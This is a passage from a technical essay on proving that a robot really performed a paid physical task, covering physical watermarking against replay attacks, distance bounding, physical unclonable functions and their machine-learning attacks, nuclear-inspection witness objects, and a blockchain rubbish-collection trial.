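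PAtt changes the order of operations, which doesn't help a robot that only drives along a corridor. Physical watermarking works for any continuous movement. Mo and Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 to defend against replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds the controller old sensor readings while the machine does something else.

Statistical detectors that compare readings with a physical model can miss a replay attack completely. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, explains that if the attacker picks a recording from a time when the machine was doing the same work, the residuals have the same statistics as in normal operation. In a simulation of a one-jointed robot in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), a replay attack began after 70 seconds, and the detector's output never crossed its alarm threshold.

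A watermark gives the current run a feature that old recordings lack. If the controller wants to send the command u*, it sends

u = u* + e

instead, where e is a small random signal that the attacker doesn't know. The machine's real movement will then contain a trace of e. A recording will contain a trace of some earlier random signal, which has nothing to do with the present one.

One way to test for e is to check whether the readings are correlated with it, as *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) describes. For a robot whose speed sensor reports the commanded speed plus some noise, the verifier can calculate

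T = average of eₖ × (yₖ − u*ₖ),

where yₖ is the reading at step k. If the readings are live, T tends towards the variance of e. If they come from a recording of a similar drive, it tends towards zero.

Suppose a delivery robot should drive at 100 centimetres per second, and the watermark adds or subtracts 2 at random. Four readings might look like this:

| Wobble e | Live reading minus 100 | Product | Replayed reading minus 100 | Product |
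|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| −2 | −4 | 8 | +2 | −4 |
| +2 | +2 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **5** | | **0.5** |

The expected averages are 4 and 0, so a threshold of 2 separates the two cases. Four readings would be far too few in practice because the noise can be larger than the wobble. If wheel slip and sensor errors have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres per second, the verifier needs about 400 readings, or 40 seconds at ten readings per second, to get both error rates below one in a thousand.

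The original scheme used a different test, which Rubio-Hernan et al. (2017) describe as an adaptation of a fault detector that relies on a linear model of the machine. The model's predictions account for e, so a recording produces unusually large residuals. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) developed a more general procedure that traces the private signal around the control loop to expose malicious sensors.

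### What the wobble costs

A watermark makes the robot drive slightly worse by adding small deliberate errors to its movement. In the delivery example, each random step shifts the robot 2 millimetres forwards or backwards. These errors partly cancel out, but after 400 steps the robot will typically be about 4 centimetres from its planned position unless it corrects itself. An error of that size hardly matters on a pavement, but it would on an assembly line.

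The customer could halve the wobble to make the drive smoother, but the test would then need four times as many readings. Those would take 160 seconds, by which time the typical drift would again be 4 centimetres. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem that balances control performance against detection. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* caps the loss of control performance and designs the system to detect as well as possible within that limit. In 1,000 simulated runs for each of two kinds of watermark, this joint design raised the detection rate and shortened the detection delay.

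The newest work extends watermarking to cameras, whose images no simple equation can predict. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers change after a command. A third network adjusts the size of the wobble as the robot works. The detector compares the predicted numbers with those computed from the images it receives.

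They tested the system on a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm, which had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Midway through each run, the attacker replaced the live images with recorded ones. In 29 of 30 runs with the watermark, the detector raised its first alarm after the attack began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised alarms both before and after the attack began. Without the watermark, it detected none of the 30 attacks.

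However, the watermarked system raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs with no attack. That rate may be acceptable for an emergency stop. With an emergency stop, the simulated robot never came within 3 centimetres of the human arm, whereas without one it did so in 20 of 30 attacked runs. But a customer who withheld payment after every alarm would leave a fifth of honest jobs unpaid.

A watermark can be a change in timing instead of a movement. *Scanning the Cycle* (2021) adds a random delay to a PLC's control program, which changes the length of its cycle. The paper notes that the delay behaves as a nonce, and it reports supporting experiments on a real water-treatment testbed.

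### Keeping the wobble from the owner

Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe the watermark. This is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who has taken over a camera feed, but much less so if it's the robot's owner, because the robot has to carry out the wobble.

The customer could choose e and send it encrypted to a sealed chip that controls the motors. The owner couldn't predict e or read the message, but could learn each value almost as soon as the robot acted on it, by measuring the current in the motor cables or filming the wheels. Security therefore depends on whether the owner can use these watermark values to forge a convincing answer before the deadline.

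### Timing a reply at the speed of light

Distance bounding sets a deadline that no amount of engineering can beat, because it relies on the speed of light. A trusted radio beacon sends a challenge to the robot and measures the time t until the reply arrives. If the robot needs t_proc to process the challenge, its distance d satisfies

d ≤ c(t − t_proc)/2,

where c is the speed of light. Dividing by 2 accounts for the journey there and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the timing changes the result by about 15 centimetres.

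This is why the robot can't just sign the challenge and send it back. Signing takes at least microseconds, and each microsecond of uncertainty in the timing adds 150 metres of uncertainty to the distance. In 1993, Brands and Chaum proposed a protocol that needs almost no computation during the timed part. The prover, here the robot, commits to a string of secret bits in advance. The beacon then sends random bits one at a time, and the prover immediately combines each with the next secret bit and returns the result. Afterwards, the prover signs the whole exchange. A prover that is too far away has to send each reply before the challenge arrives, so it has to guess. The chance of guessing 20 bits correctly is about one in a million.

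A dishonest owner can exploit the processing time to make a robot seem closer than it is. Suppose the customer puts a beacon beside the bin and wants the robot within 3 metres. The radio signal takes 20 nanoseconds for the round trip. If the robot's normal chip takes 100 nanoseconds to reply, the customer will accept anything up to 120. An owner who installs a chip that replies in 40 nanoseconds saves 60, so the robot can be 9 metres farther away and still pass. The customer should therefore base the limit on the shortest processing time that any chip could achieve, not the one in the robot's data sheet.

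A robot can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. Distance bounding is therefore useful for proving that a robot was near a beacon, but it doesn't prove that a drone stayed out of a zone. It would also expose the relayed satellite signals that can deceive a drone's positioning receiver.

The test also locates only the device that holds the key. An owner who can copy the key could put the copy in a cheap radio next to the bin and keep the robot at home.

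### Colluding provers

Several beacons should be able to determine a position more exactly than one can, just as several satellites do, but only if provers in different places don't work together. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved this limitation in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009).

The attack is easiest to see on a straight line. Two beacons stand at opposite ends of a corridor, and the robot claims to be at a point P between them. The left beacon sends a message x and the right one sends y, timed so that both reach P at the same moment. A robot at P can immediately calculate an answer from x and y and send it to both beacons.

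Now suppose nobody is at P, but one accomplice stands between the left beacon and P, and another between P and the right beacon. The left accomplice receives x, keeps a copy and forwards it to the right accomplice, who does the same with y in the other direction. The message y reaches the left accomplice just when an honest answer from P would pass the same spot on its way to the left beacon. The left accomplice now has both messages, calculates the same answer and sends it to the left beacon, where it arrives exactly when expected. The right accomplice answers the right beacon in the same way.

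Adding beacons or using harder calculations doesn't help, as long as the accomplices can calculate as quickly as the honest robot. The proof assumes that the accomplices can copy, store and forward everything they receive, and that they differ from the honest robot only in position. The result applies to classical messages, which anyone can copy. Quantum messages block this simple version of the attack, but accomplices who share enough entanglement can still cheat.

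Each assumption suggests a defence. Chandran and colleagues showed that position verification becomes possible if the beacons send so much random data that no accomplice can keep or pass on all of it. The other defence is to use a key that exists in only one chip and can't be extracted by the owner. That chip can't be close to both accomplices at once, so at least one reply would be late. In practice, secure positioning of a robot still depends on trusted hardware.

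### A prover with a good simulator

The main objection to physical challenges is that a computer can easily calculate a robot arm's movement faster than the arm can make it, whereas a radio message can't travel faster than light. A prover with a good simulator of its own robot can receive the challenge, calculate the expected readings and send them without moving anything.

For the bottle, the simulator is a single formula. If a is the upward acceleration in metres per second squared, the sensor should read about 25 × (1 + a/9.8) grams. A laptop can produce all ten answers before the real arm starts its first movement, and it can add random noise to make them look realistic.

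Malware can already calculate false measurements instead of replaying recordings, at least in the laboratory. Garcia compares Stuxnet with Harvey, which researchers built in 2017. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian nuclear facilities, replayed old, normal measurements to the operators, so an unpredictable challenge would probably have exposed it. Harvey hides in a PLC's firmware and uses a physical model to calculate false measurements as the system changes. In a demonstration on a power system, the operators' screen showed these false measurements instead of the real ones. PAtt's developers knew this danger well, because four of them, including Garcia, had helped build Harvey.

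Watermarks have the same weakness. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* found that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches attackers who only eavesdrop on the system, but not those who also work out a model of how it behaves. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems* describes an attacker who combines such knowledge with some of the live signals to produce "stealthy virtual outputs", and proposes a more robust watermark in response. But that attacker can read only a subset of the signals, whereas a robot's owner can potentially read all of them.

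A better model on the verifier's side doesn't solve the problem. PAtt's verifier needs a precise model of the arm to predict the correct trace, but the owner has the arm itself and can measure it for months. The owner's simulator only has to stay within the error that the verifier allows an honest arm.

Sometimes the owner doesn't even need a simulator. The arm with four screws can take them in only 24 orders, so the owner can record a trace of each and play back whichever one matches the challenge. With 20 screws there are more than two billion billion orders, far too many to record. But there are only 380 ways to move from one screw to another, and an owner could record those and join them together. Joining recordings fails only if each movement depends noticeably on the ones before it, for example because the arm is still vibrating.

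### Making simulation harder

A tight deadline helps if the cheat has little computing power. Malware confined to a PLC has to share a slow processor with the control program, and PAtt's time limit leaves it little time for other computation. An owner who connected a laptop could easily meet the same limit. For a whole arm, a half-second deadline mainly stops people who want to stage the scene by hand.

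Signing at the sensor makes a bigger difference. If a sealed chip in the gripper signs the force readings, the owner has to press on the real sensor with the right force at the right time to fake them. A small motor that shakes a 25-gram piece of wood could do that, and the owner could reuse it for every job. Also requiring signed images and joint positions would make such a device harder to build. Garcia mentions a related advantage in PAtt, where one motor's output affects many sensors.

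Some physical effects also take a lot of computation to predict. A rigid arm in empty space is easy to simulate, but splashing water or a crumpled cloth is much harder. However, the verifier also has to predict the effect, or at least recognise a correct one, and the owner can use most of the same shortcuts. For example, the camera detector by Parameshwaran and colleagues checks only the 64 numbers that its network extracts from each image. A cheat with a copy of the network might not need a convincing picture of the room, only an image that produces the right numbers.

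Besides watermarking the commands, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a "moving target" approach, in which the defender varies the machine's own dynamics to expose stealthy attacks. An attacker's old model of the system would then be wrong. When the owner controls the robot, the customer would have to introduce the change from outside, perhaps with a prepared object whose properties the owner doesn't know.

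### Reading the answer from outside

The simulator is useless if the verifier gets the answer from a sensor that the prover can't feed simulated data. A robot's own movement data is a poor substitute for such a sensor because it can be falsified. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) manipulated seven industrial robots from six manufacturers while sending the monitoring system false data that showed the robots working normally. They attribute the failure of existing detectors to the assumption that the movement data is authentic.

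*Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection* describes an earlier system, from several of the same researchers, that checks a robot's reported movements against a separate source. A module on the robot's power line measures how much electricity it draws, and the system compares this with the power the reported movements should have needed. The team evaluated it on three models of industrial robot over more than 2,000 work cycles. It is a sensible defence for a factory worried about hackers, but an owner who wants to deceive a customer could run a second robot, or any machine with a similar power demand, from the same cable.

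A camera owned by someone else is better. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) developed a watermark that an outsider can detect from a robot's visible movements. They argue that logs on the robot aren't enough after an accident because the crash may have destroyed them or someone may have altered them.

Many learned robot controllers already add a little randomness to each action. The method replaces this with random-looking noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a chosen band of frequencies. An auditor with the key generates the same noise and checks how closely the observed movement follows it within that band. The comparison tolerates a good deal of distortion. If the robot's motors and body respond to commands in a fixed, linear way, they change the size and timing of each frequency but not its relationship to the original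 signal. The auditor also tries different playback speeds, since the camera and the robot don't share a clock.

Amir and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot, using motion-capture cameras to record 50 seconds of driving at a time. Over 40 repetitions, it was among the best at distinguishing watermarked from ordinary driving. The watermark didn't noticeably change the robot's performance and was hard to detect with the wrong key. The results with a single ordinary camera come from simulations in which the camera always had a clear view. In a real hall, people and furniture would make detection harder.

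The watermark is meant to identify stolen or unauthorised control software, so its key stays the same from job to job. For a paid task, the customer could send a new key each time, making the watermark a fresh challenge. The owner couldn't answer it with an old recording or a simulator, because the camera would film what was actually in the hall.

A customer with a trusted camera in the hall could film the bottle going into the bin. The watermark also links the robot in the film to the robot that signed the report. If the key went only to that robot's trusted chip, and the robot in the film moves with the right wobble, the owner can't easily claim the fee for a job done by another machine.

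## Objects that show what was done to them

A customer who can't put a camera in the hall may still be able to measure an object in advance and give it to the robot's owner to place there. The object's later behaviour can reveal its temperature, its position or whether somebody has altered it. In 2015, Rührmair and colleagues called this kind of evidence a virtual proof of reality.

In a virtual proof, the owner's side has no secret key and no sensor that the customer must trust, and the owner may open the object and study it with any available technology. The proof therefore works only if nobody can imitate the object's responses without having the object in the right state.

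The prepared object is called a witness object. In a private set-up, the verifier measures it before handing it over and keeps the results secret. Rührmair and colleagues also outline public virtual proofs, though they didn't build one. In these, the prover may make the object, and anyone can check its responses with a published simulation. The simulation has to run more slowly than the real object, so that a prover who uses it in place of the object answers too late.

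They sometimes also assume that the prover's surroundings are a closed system, which exchanges only digital messages with the outside. This lets the verifier conclude that the object is in that place. A bank card inside a cash machine comes close to meeting the assumption. A hall with a door isn't closed, so the owner can take the object home, or forward the customer's requests to an accomplice who has it.

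Most of these witness objects are physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which respond to an input in a way that depends on manufacturing randomness nobody can practically copy. The input, such as a string of bits or the angle of a laser, is called the challenge, and the measured output is called the response. A strong PUF has so many possible challenges that nobody can record all the responses.

### A chip that shows its temperature

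PUF designers usually try to make responses independent of temperature. Rührmair and colleagues wanted the opposite, a circuit whose responses change with temperature but with little else. Suppose a delivery robot has to keep a meal at 63 °C, and the customer supplies such a chip for the food box:

1. The customer brings the chip to each temperature of interest, applies random challenges and records the responses in a secret list.
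2. The customer hands the chip to the robot's owner.
3. During the delivery, the owner claims that the chip is at 63 °C.
4. The customer picks random entries recorded at 63 °C and sends the challenges without the responses.
5. The robot applies the challenges to the chip and returns what it measures.
6. The customer compares the answers with the list, accepts if nearly all of them match, and deletes the entries.

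Deleting the entries does the work of a nonce.

The researchers built the test circuit from four bistable rings. Each ring is a loop of 64 stages with two logic gates per stage, and at each stage one bit of the challenge selects which gate joins the loop. Tiny differences between the gates determine which of two states the loop settles into, and that state gives a response of 0 or 1. The circuit's final response is 1 if an odd number of the rings give 1.

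They tested one such circuit with a million challenges at temperatures from 27 to 75 °C, in steps of 4 degrees. Between any two temperatures, 3.1% to 10.7% of the responses differed. They also measured every response seven times at the same temperature, and never found more than 1.4% of challenges with a response that changed even once.

The proof works because a chip at the claimed temperature gives wrong responses to at most 1.4% of challenges on average, while a chip at another tested temperature gives wrong responses to at least 3.1%. If the customer sends 4,000 challenges, those rates correspond to at most 56 and at least 124 wrong responses. A customer who accepts up to 88 will reject fewer than one in a thousand true claims and accept fewer than one in a thousand false ones. If the two ranges overlapped, the customer could not tell some temperatures apart, however many challenges they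 sent.

The researchers left tests on large numbers of these circuits to future work, but a customer can check each chip during set-up. The protocol also assumes that the supply voltage has little effect. If that assumption is wrong, the owner, who controls the voltage, might use it to imitate a change in temperature.

Even with a perfect chip, the customer learns only the chip's temperature. The owner could keep the chip on a small heater while the meal goes cold.

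### Learning to predict the responses

In 2015, Rührmair and colleagues expected their four-ring circuit to resist every known attack at a fixed temperature. That is no longer true.

A ring with 64 stages has more than 18 billion billion possible challenges, but its behaviour is much simpler than this number suggests. A rough model of one ring is

response = sign(c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₆₄w₆₄),

where each c is a challenge bit, written as +1 or −1, and each w reflects the difference in strength between the two gates at that stage. An attacker who estimates the 64 values of w can predict responses to challenges that nobody has ever applied. Combining four rings makes the estimation harder, and older learning methods failed at it.

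In *Going Deep*, Khalafalla, Elmohr and Gebotys (2020) successfully attacked the same four-ring design on the same family of chip using deep neural networks. After training on 10,000 challenges and responses, their network predicted 98.1% of new responses correctly, and after 20,000 it predicted 99.2%.

A network that is wrong 0.8% of the time would make about 32 mistakes in the 4,000-challenge test, well below the limit of 88. Even the weaker network would usually pass, with about 76 mistakes. The owner of the delivery robot could heat the chip to 63 °C once, record 20,000 responses, and use a computer to answer for every later meal. Khalafalla and colleagues worked only at room temperature and left out challenges where the rings didn't settle, about a fifth of the total, so an attack on a real food box might do somewhat worse. But the owner has the chip and can collect far more than 20,000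 responses.

Other designs have a similar history. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists one PUF proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another that lasted from 2020 to 2024. Some broken designs had passed standard tests of randomness. The survey *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) also warns against assuming that a PUF is unpredictable because it has many possible challenges.

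Fei and colleagues argue that the field has had no valid measure of resistance to learning and has relied on experiments with whatever attacks existed at the time. They propose a way to estimate how well any attacker could predict a new response from those already seen. Until such estimates are well established, the fact that nobody has broken a new chip is weak evidence that it resists learning. A customer can reduce the risk by handing the object over just before the job, which leaves the owner less time to collect responses.

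### Two blocks and a laser

Another kind of PUF uses light. When a laser shines through a transparent block full of randomly placed glass beads, the light scatters and forms a speckle pattern of bright and dark spots behind the block. The point and angle at which the beam enters are the challenge, and the pattern is the response.

When the beam passes through two blocks in a row, the pattern also depends on the gap between them. Rührmair and colleagues used this to prove the size of that gap. The procedure is the same as for temperature, except that the verifier records patterns at several distances. The laser and the camera on the prover's side can be ordinary, untrusted equipment.

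The team made ten blocks from silicone and glass beads and tested them as five pairs, with ten random challenges at each of three distances. They converted each pattern into a string of bits. Taking a pair out of its holder and putting it back at the same distance changed 8.7% of the bits on average, while changing the distance changed 36.3%. This gap is much larger than the one in the temperature test. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for the smallest change in distance the system can detect, so the experiment is best taken as evidence only that the system can distinguish the three distances tested.

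For a parcel delivery, the customer could fix one block inside a locker and attach the other to the parcel. A correct pattern would then show that the two blocks were together, but it would show that they were in the locker only if the owner could not remove the block fixed there.

Optical blocks are also open to imitation. Rührmair and colleagues estimate that a pair has about 100 billion challenges, so an owner making a thousand measurements per second would need about three years to record every response. But Albright, Gelfand and Dixon point out in *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2023) that neighbouring laser positions give similar patterns, and they class the original optical design as weak because its set of challenges is limited.

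A later design adds a screen whose pixels can each block part of the beam, so the number of challenges grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This doesn't solve the problem in ordinary materials, because the light fields from different parts of the screen add up. Albright and colleagues proved that an attacker can learn such a PUF to any accuracy, even from noisy measurements, and that the number of measurements needed grows only polynomially. Their result leaves open whether strongly nonlinear materials, in which the light's intensity changes how the material bends it, are safer.

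### A layer nobody can put back

Temperature and distance describe an object's state. A proof of irreversible change comes closer to proving an action, because it shows that something happened to the object during a known period. Rührmair and colleagues call it a virtual proof of destruction, and their optical version puts one PUF inside another:

1. The verifier makes a block and records some of its speckle patterns.
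2. The verifier encloses the block in an outer layer with its own random beads, records patterns for the whole object and hands it over.
3. When the job begins, the verifier sends challenges for the whole object. Correct responses show that the outer layer is still there.
4. The prover removes the outer layer.
5. The verifier sends challenges for the inner block. Correct responses show that the block is now exposed.

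The removal must have taken place between the first challenge in step 3 and the last response in step 5. This conclusion depends on four conditions:

- The whole object has too many challenges for the prover to record all the responses. Otherwise the prover could remove the layer early and answer step 3 from the recording.
- Nobody can copy the object. Otherwise the prover could destroy the copy.
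- Nobody can restore the outer layer after removing it.
- Nobody can find out the inner block's responses, by measurement or simulation, while the layer is in place.

For the test, the team put silicone blocks inside gelatine capsules. Small pyramid-shaped indentations held the capsule in place so nobody could pull it off in one piece, and water dissolved the gelatine without damaging the silicone. With five objects and ten challenges, the patterns of the recovered blocks differed from the originals by an average of 10.9%, and those of the enclosed blocks differed by 35.7%. These measurements show that a verifier can distinguish an enclosed block from an exposed one, but not whether a determined cheat could meet the challenges another way.

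To check that a robot has mopped a floor, a customer could glue down several capsules that dissolve in water and see afterwards whether their inner blocks are exposed. If prying a block loose would break it, the robot's owner couldn't dip it in a glass of water instead. But the owner could still pour a little water over each capsule and leave the rest of the floor dirty.

*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) presents a witness object made of gel that records exposure to radiation. Each cubic centimetre of the gel contains thousands of tiny droplets. A neutron above a certain energy can turn a droplet into a bubble about six times as wide, which pushes the surrounding particles aside and permanently changes the speckle pattern.

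An inspector records some of the gel's patterns, brings the gel to a weapons site and later compares them with new ones, which the host can measure with its own equipment. An unchanged pattern shows that no such neutrons disturbed the gel, so this kind of object is useful for supporting claims that something did not happen. The inspector also has to make sure that the gel was where it should have been. In the proposed inspection, the two sides shuffle the sensors after the exposure so that the host can't expose dummies and keep the real ones safe elsewhere.

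### Monitoring a closed room by radio

A later project, involving Rührmair and others in Bochum, Princeton and Harvard, used a whole room as a witness object. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's aim of checking from a distance that nobody had moved stored nuclear warheads. Radio waves bounce off the walls and everything in the room, so the signal between two antennas depends on the position of every object.

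The host could defeat a simple version of this system by replaying a recording of the undisturbed room. The team therefore added 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors, whose angles form the challenge. The inspector visits once, installs the equipment, secretly records the responses to many random settings and seals the room. Afterwards the inspector regularly sends a setting from the secret list, and the host has to return the response quickly. The inspector can also send settings that aren't on the list. Nobody can check the responses to these, but the host doesn't know which ones they are.

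The researchers built the system in a 6-metre steel container filled with empty drums in place of warheads. Each response contained the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Over four weeks, responses to the same setting stayed similar and were clearly different from responses to other settings. Moving a drum about 1 millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations above the usual variation. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

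Ruhr University Bochum's *New technology for monitoring nuclear disarmament* reports that an earlier trial in a lunchbox was far more sensitive, detecting a shift of 0.4 micrometres. Christof Paar, one of the researchers, explains in it that so much precision may be unnecessary because the system also has to avoid false alarms.

Each mirror has about eight positions that the inspector can reliably distinguish, so 20 mirrors have 8²⁰, or about a billion billion, different settings. Measuring one setting takes 0.4 seconds, so recording them all would take around 15 billion years. As with the chips, the greater danger is a model that learns from examples. The team trained several kinds of model, and their best neural network couldn't fool the inspector after a million examples with 16 or 20 mirrors. From the trend in its errors, they estimated that it would need about 3 million examples to succeed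 with 16 mirrors and 11 million with 20. Collecting 11 million would take about eight weeks.

Eight weeks is short for a warhead store, which may need monitoring for years. If the inspector sends one setting per minute, the equipment is idle more than 99% of the time, and the host can use it to collect examples. The design could use more than 20 mirrors, which would help, but the data suggest that the number of examples an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of mirrors.

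The same equipment could check that a cleaning robot stayed out of a closed bedroom, but the timing would have to change, because a robot could enter and leave within a minute. If it put everything back in place, the next response would look normal.

Another line of research on warheads uses physical zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host prove a fact about a weapon without revealing its design. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gave the first formal treatment. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser) describes a protocol in which the host prepares films that already carry a negative image of a warhead. The inspector decides at random which film goes behind which weapon. If a weapon matches its film, the new exposure cancels out the negative and leaves a uniform grey that reveals nothing. A host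 who hides one fake among 25 weapons has a 96% chance of being caught. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a related method is feasible. These inspections require both parties to be in the same place, so they don't help a customer who can't visit the hall.

### Data that a robot meets on the job

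A witness object can also be just a piece of information that the robot finds only by doing the work. In *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) used this idea to let robots show one another which steps of a shared mission they had completed.

The method stores the mission in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For each step, the operator hashes what the robot should sense, such as "red", and what it should do, such as "carry to target". Hashing these two values together gives a leaf of the tree. The operator then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. Every robot receives the hashes but not the instructions behind them.

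A robot that finds a red cell combines the hash of "red" with the hash of each action it can perform. If one combination matches the leaf for the current step, its action is the one to perform. To prove the match to another robot, it sends the two hashes for the step along with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. The other robot recalculates the root and compares it with its own copy. For a mission with m steps, where m is a power of two, a proof contains log₂(m) + 2 hashes, so each proof in an eight-step mission contains five hashes, or 160 bytes.

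The team tried the method in simulation and with real wheeled robots. Up to 16 of them delivered colours in a secret order, and up to 28 arranged themselves into a maze. The calculations are light enough for much longer missions. The robots' small on-board computer checked a proof in about 0.002 seconds with a tree for a LEGO model of 7,541 pieces.

The proof shows that the robot knows the right data, but not that it performed the step. The simulated colour mission had only eight colours and one action, so a cheating robot could hash all eight combinations without moving. A robot can also produce the proof as soon as it sees the colour, before it has carried anything. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof doesn't guarantee execution, and suggest adding the location to each step's hash.

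Guessing is easy to prevent. For the bottle job, the customer could print a random 128-bit code on the bottom of the bin, where the robot's camera can read it only from directly above. A correct code would show that somebody had looked into the bin, but one photograph of it could be reused for every later job. A PUF in the bin would be better, because each challenge requires a different response.

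### A tagged bottle

Suppose the customer glues an optical block to the bottle and another to the bin. The blocks have to line up precisely, because even a turn of about 0.3 degrees changes the pattern. A bottle dropped into an ordinary bin would almost never give the right response, so the customer would need something like a bottle crate, with slots that hold each bottle in the same position.

Before the job, the customer puts the bottle in its slot, records some speckle patterns and leaves the bottle somewhere in the hall. When the robot reports that it has finished, the customer sends a few challenges. The robot shines its laser through both blocks and returns the patterns. If they match the recorded ones, the bottle's block is next to the crate's block. A recording of an earlier job or a 25-gram piece of wood would not have produced the same patterns. The customer can also limit payment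 to once per tag, so the owner gains nothing by taking the bottle out and collecting it again.

The owner could still peel the block off the bottle and put only the block in the slot. A tag that breaks on removal would prevent this. The owner could also detach the crate's block and carry it to the bottle, so it must also break on removal. Neither tag shows whether this robot, another robot or a person moved the bottle.

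Preparing the objects takes far too much work for a task like picking up a bottle. The customer has to make the tags, measure them in a precise holder and deliver them without letting the owner see the list. Each proof also uses up some of the recorded responses. This effort is easier to justify for goods that already pass through the customer's hands and are worth tracking, such as drums of hazardous waste.

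When there are many items, the customer can save work by measuring only some of them, an approach similar to the unverifiable settings in the radio system. Suppose the hall has 20 bottles with similar blocks, and the customer has measured only five. The robot has to return patterns for all 20, and the owner doesn't know which ones the customer can check. If the owner has the robot collect patterns from only ten bottles, chosen at random, there is a 1.6% chance that those ten include all five.

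That calculation covers only the bottles the customer planted. Bottles that visitors leave behind have no tags, and an owner who notices this can have the robot collect the tagged ones and ignore the rest.

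## Independent witnesses, deposits and payment

Untagged bottles are less of a problem if the bin reports what lands in it. A customer who installs such a bin gets evidence from a machine that the robot's owner doesn't control. If the bin's report reaches the customer unchanged, the control premise is false, because not everything the customer learns passes through the owner's equipment or surroundings.

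### Three days of paid rubbish collection

Groshev and Castelló Ferrer tried this arrangement in a university laboratory for three days in September 2025. Their system, RODEO, runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. Payments go through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. A job went like this:

1. Somebody left rubbish in the laboratory. The organisation running the trial posted a task and placed 100 tokens in escrow, where a smart contract held them until the job was settled.
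2. A contract assigned the task to an available robot. There was only one, a wheeled base with an arm.
3. The robot drove to the rubbish, picked it up and took it to a smart bin. It showed the item to the bin's camera, learned which compartment to use and dropped the item in.
4. The robot submitted a recording of its movements and messages.
5. A verification oracle, a service that judges evidence of a physical task and triggers or refuses payment, replayed the recording in a simulator at three times normal speed. It checked the robot's route and stops, the arm's movements, the opening of the gripper at the bin, and the bin's success message.
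6. If the oracle approved, the contract paid the robot. If not, it refunded the organisation.

The robot completed 51 collections and bought eight battery charges from the organisation at 200 tokens each. A collection took a median of 3.2 minutes, and the oracle needed another 1.1 minutes to reach a verdict. The robot's balance rose from 2,000 tokens to 4,100, enough by the researchers' calculation for up to 88 more hours of operation. The tokens had no value outside the experiment.

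These figures don't quite add up. Fifty-one fees minus eight charges should have raised the robot's balance by 3,500 tokens, but it rose by only 2,100. The paper doesn't explain the 1,400-token difference, which equals 14 collection fees. The payments are on a public test network, so somebody could presumably trace them.

The trial shows that a robot can do a job, submit evidence and collect a fee without anyone handling the payment. It provides little evidence of soundness, because the only robot in it had no reason to cheat.

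### The bin's message passes through the robot

*iTrash* (Ortega and Castelló Ferrer, 2025) describes a smart bin. An AI model uses a camera image of the item to choose a compartment for paper, plastic or organic waste. A proximity sensor at the rim of each compartment then detects when something goes in.

The rim sensors are necessary because people don't always throw away what they show to the camera. In a five-day test with students and staff, 12 of the 79 items shown to the camera never went into the bin. Most of the 12 were phones, wallets and earphones, probably because people were curious about how the bin worked. But a proximity sensor detects only that something is near, so a hand or an empty gripper could presumably trigger it too.

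In RODEO, the bin sends its message to the robot, which saves it in its recording. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer don't describe any signature from the bin, and they acknowledge that a robot could submit spoofed messages or replayed telemetry. The oracle checks two kinds of evidence, but both come from a file that the robot's owner controls, so the control premise is still true despite the second machine.

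The project's own software shows that the oracle can approve payment for a delivery that no robot made. The version that Groshev and Castelló Ferrer released in March 2026 includes a demonstration in which a program stands in for the robot. The program accepts a task called "Package delivery", submits a recording and receives 100 tokens. According to the oracle's summary, the robot's base moved 10.956 metres (the minimum is 0.1), the arm moved, and the recording contains the bin's "correct" flag, which is about rubbish rather than a package. The demonstration is only meant to show that the software works, so it would be unfair to call it an attack.

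The researchers plan to add signing hardware or a sealed recording. That would prevent later edits to the file, but malicious software could still forge the bin's message before the robot seals the recording. A better solution is to give the bin its own key, so that it can sign the task number, the customer's nonce, the time and the result for each job. The robot itself could then safely deliver the message.

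### How much a second source adds

We can calculate the value of the bin's signature using invented but plausible numbers. We assume that 90% of claimed pickups are real. The robot's record looks right for 99% of real pickups and 50% of false ones, while the bin confirms 97% of real pickups and 2% of false ones.

If the two sources err independently, both support the claim in 0.99 × 0.97 = 96.03% of real cases, and in 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% of false ones. The customer pays only when both do. The share of false claims among the paid ones is then

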